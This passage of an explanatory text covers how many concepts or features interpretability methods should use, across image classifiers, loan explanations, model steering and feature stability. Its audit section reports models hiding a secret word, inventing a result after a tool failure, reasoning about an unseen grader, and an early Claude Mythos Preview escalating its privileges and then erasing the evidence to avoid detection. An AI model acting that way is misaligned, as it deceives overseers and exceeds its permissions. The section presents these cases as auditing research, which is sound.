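A person reviewing at most ten concepts can easily decide which ones describe a bird. Removing the other concepts raised accuracy on water birds on land by almost 14 points, but lowered it by about two points on the usual combinations of bird and background. Accuracy on water birds was still 20 points lower on land than on water. Some of the concepts named after birds may also respond to the background. Rao and colleagues report this experiment only for five concepts per class, so it doesn't show that five is the best number.

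If the concepts shown don't account for a particular error, the developer should look at the omitted share for that image before removing anything. A larger k may reveal the concept responsible.

### Auditing a language model for hidden knowledge

An auditor doesn't know in advance which feature will matter, and missing it can be worse than having to read a long list. So it makes sense to use many features and have a program search them. A conversation of 1,000 tokens with 100 active features per token produces 100,000 items. If the program flags one in 1,000, a person has 100 to read. Auditors can choose the number of active features and the flagging rate by hiding known facts in a model and measuring how many they find at each setting.

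*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* provides tests of this kind for free-text descriptions. In one, Qwen3-8B had to identify the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of the questions, the model answered more accurately from descriptions of four to eight of its own activations, taken at random positions, than from the text itself. The descriptions therefore revealed knowledge that the model didn't report when asked directly. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, so auditors of stronger models would need to choose facts that those models can't readily report.

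A few random positions were enough here because the author's age or language can influence the whole text. Other information appears only briefly. In models trained to keep a secret word, the word appeared mostly in descriptions of activations from the start of the reply. Averaging the activations over more tokens before describing them leaves less to read, but it made the secret word harder to find. When a model had invented a result after a tool failed, averaging helped until the window became longer than the invented passage. An auditor who doesn't know how long the signal lasts should try several window lengths.

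The descriptions sometimes became less useful as reconstruction improved. Scores on the book-period test and on a test of hidden mathematical reasoning rose during the first 100 training steps and later fell, while the reconstruction score kept improving. An auditor should therefore compare settings on audit tests instead of relying on explained variance.

Anthropic already uses these descriptions in audits. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, researchers used them to find cases where the model appeared to reason about a grader not mentioned in the prompt or its output. Another investigation looked at an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that had devised an exploit to gain extra privileges and then removed the evidence. The descriptions characterised the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. These cases show that the method can produce useful leads, but they don't show how long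 the descriptions need to be.

### Explaining a decision to the person affected

Someone who receives a decision needs to know what determined it and what might change it. Showing them a fixed number of concepts doesn't guarantee that they learn either. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) calls the length of displayed concept lists "somewhat arbitrary". It instead looks for a compact set of concepts whose scores are enough to determine the prediction, whatever the scores of the other concepts. Such a set is called a prime implicant if no concept can be dropped from it without losing this property.

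Suppose a lender's model adds 4 points for missed payments, 2 for high debt and 1 for a short time in the current job, and refuses a loan if the total exceeds 4.5. An applicant with all three has 7 points. Missed payments and high debt together give 6, which is enough for a refusal however long the applicant has been in the job. Neither is enough alone, so the explanation needs two features. Here the model determines the length of the explanation, so no one has to choose k.

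However, this explanation could mislead the applicant about what to do next. Paying off the debt would reduce the total to 5, and the model would still refuse the loan. With no missed payments, the total would be 3 and the model would approve it. Adding a short statement of a change that would reverse the decision is therefore more useful to the applicant than giving several more reasons for the refusal.

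Prime implicants can still be too long to read. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) cites a study in which Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using at most 32 concepts. The largest group of participants preferred fewer than 16, and accuracy was highest with at most eight. Eight is therefore a reasonable first limit to test, although the people affected by a decision may differ from the study's participants.

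Letting people choose how much they see also helps. In *Less or More* (2025), a study of AI recommendations on very small devices, 28 participants wanted more control over the length of explanations. Twenty-four liked the detail of the longer text, and 20 liked how quickly they could use the version without explanations. Someone who has been refused a loan probably has more reason to read the details than someone glancing at a recommendation while busy. A short explanation with an option to see everything would suit both.

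### Steering a model

For steering, the number of features has to be enough to change the model's output without changing anything else. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, chooses this number with an accuracy limit. The method works on SDXL-Turbo, a model that generates images from text:

1. Generate images of an object, such as a horse, and mark the area that the object covers.
2. Rank the SAE features by how much larger their share of the activation is in this area than in the areas that other objects cover.
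3. Train classifiers to tell patches inside the object from patches outside it, using the top k features.
4. Take the smallest k, up to 64, whose classifier reaches 95% of the accuracy of one that uses all the features.
5. Find the weakest change to these features after which a separate probe recognises the object in at most 5% of the patches where it did before.

If accuracy never falls as k rises, a binary search finds k with about six or seven classifiers instead of 64. Most patches may be background, so a classifier could meet the accuracy limit without detecting the object. For example, if the object covered 10% of the patches, a classifier that always answered "outside" would be 90% accurate.

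Baker tested the selected features on new images of 20 kinds of object. With the automatically chosen strength, the object disappeared from only 67.6% of the images, although the probe's target was 95% of patches. Later layers and the text prompt can restore what the change removed. Removal rose to 82.7% when Baker instead chose the strength by generating and scoring images. SAeUron, an older method that generates images to search for the number of features and the strength together, removed the object from 93.7%. All three methods left at least 97% of the images of other objects recognisable.

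SAeUron's search takes about 9,000 times as much computation as Baker's automatic method, but choosing the strength from generated images reduces the difference to about eight times. A classifier that needs little computation can therefore narrow down the candidates, but the final choice of k should depend on the model's output. The best features for removing a concept may also differ from the best for adding it. With strengths chosen from generated images, Baker's features scored slightly higher than SAeUron's at adding objects, even though they were worse at removing them.

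### Signs of a bad choice

Features that change between training runs suggest that the explanation depends on chance. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M from three random starting points. They counted a feature as stable if each of the other two runs had a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7.

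| Active features (k) | Features active often enough to analyse | Stable features |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 97.3% | 64.2% |
| 128 | 89.4% | 55.7% |
| 256 | 21.4% | 3.4% |

At k = 256, the number of active features is half the dimension of the activation, and most features in the dictionary are almost never active. Even among the features that were active often enough, only about 16% were stable. All the runs used the same data in the same order, which probably made their features more alike.

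Training several SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues also tried to predict a feature's stability from a single run. Using six simple statistics, such as how often a feature is active, they reached an AUC of 0.87 at k = 64. The best single predictor was how close a feature's direction is to those of its ten nearest neighbours in the dictionary. Features in crowded regions were more stable than isolated ones, although Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite.

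Stability across runs doesn't prove that k, the number of active features, is right. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that too few active features produce mixtures of concepts, and every run could learn the same mixture. Choosing k for stability alone could therefore lead to a value that is too low, so stability is weaker evidence for a value of k than instability is against it.

A large remainder is another warning, especially on the inputs that matter for the decision. Raising k helps find the cause. If the remainder shrinks quickly, the explanation had too few features. If it hardly changes, the dictionary probably lacks the right features, and using more of the existing ones won't help. New inputs may also need features that never appeared in the test data, which Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal count as a separate source of error. The measurements used to choose k may then no longer apply.

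An explanation can also leave out an item that determines which other items matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of a blood test for heart damage. An abnormal result makes heart scans relevant to predicting a patient's risk of death, while a normal one may make a chest X-ray more informative. In artificial data with an item of this kind, three methods that trained the selector and predictor together included it in 24% to 62% of cases, although it always mattered. Two of these methods were slightly more accurate than REAL-X, which always included it, so accuracy would not have revealed the omission.

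Good average accuracy can hide failures in one group. Suppose a group makes up 2% of the cases and its accuracy rises from 75% to 85% between k = 20 and k = 40. This raises the average by only 0.2 points, so the average curve would look flat, and both the bend rule and a one-point limit might select k = 20. Plotting a separate curve for each important group shows whether extra features still help the people or cases that the model serves worst.
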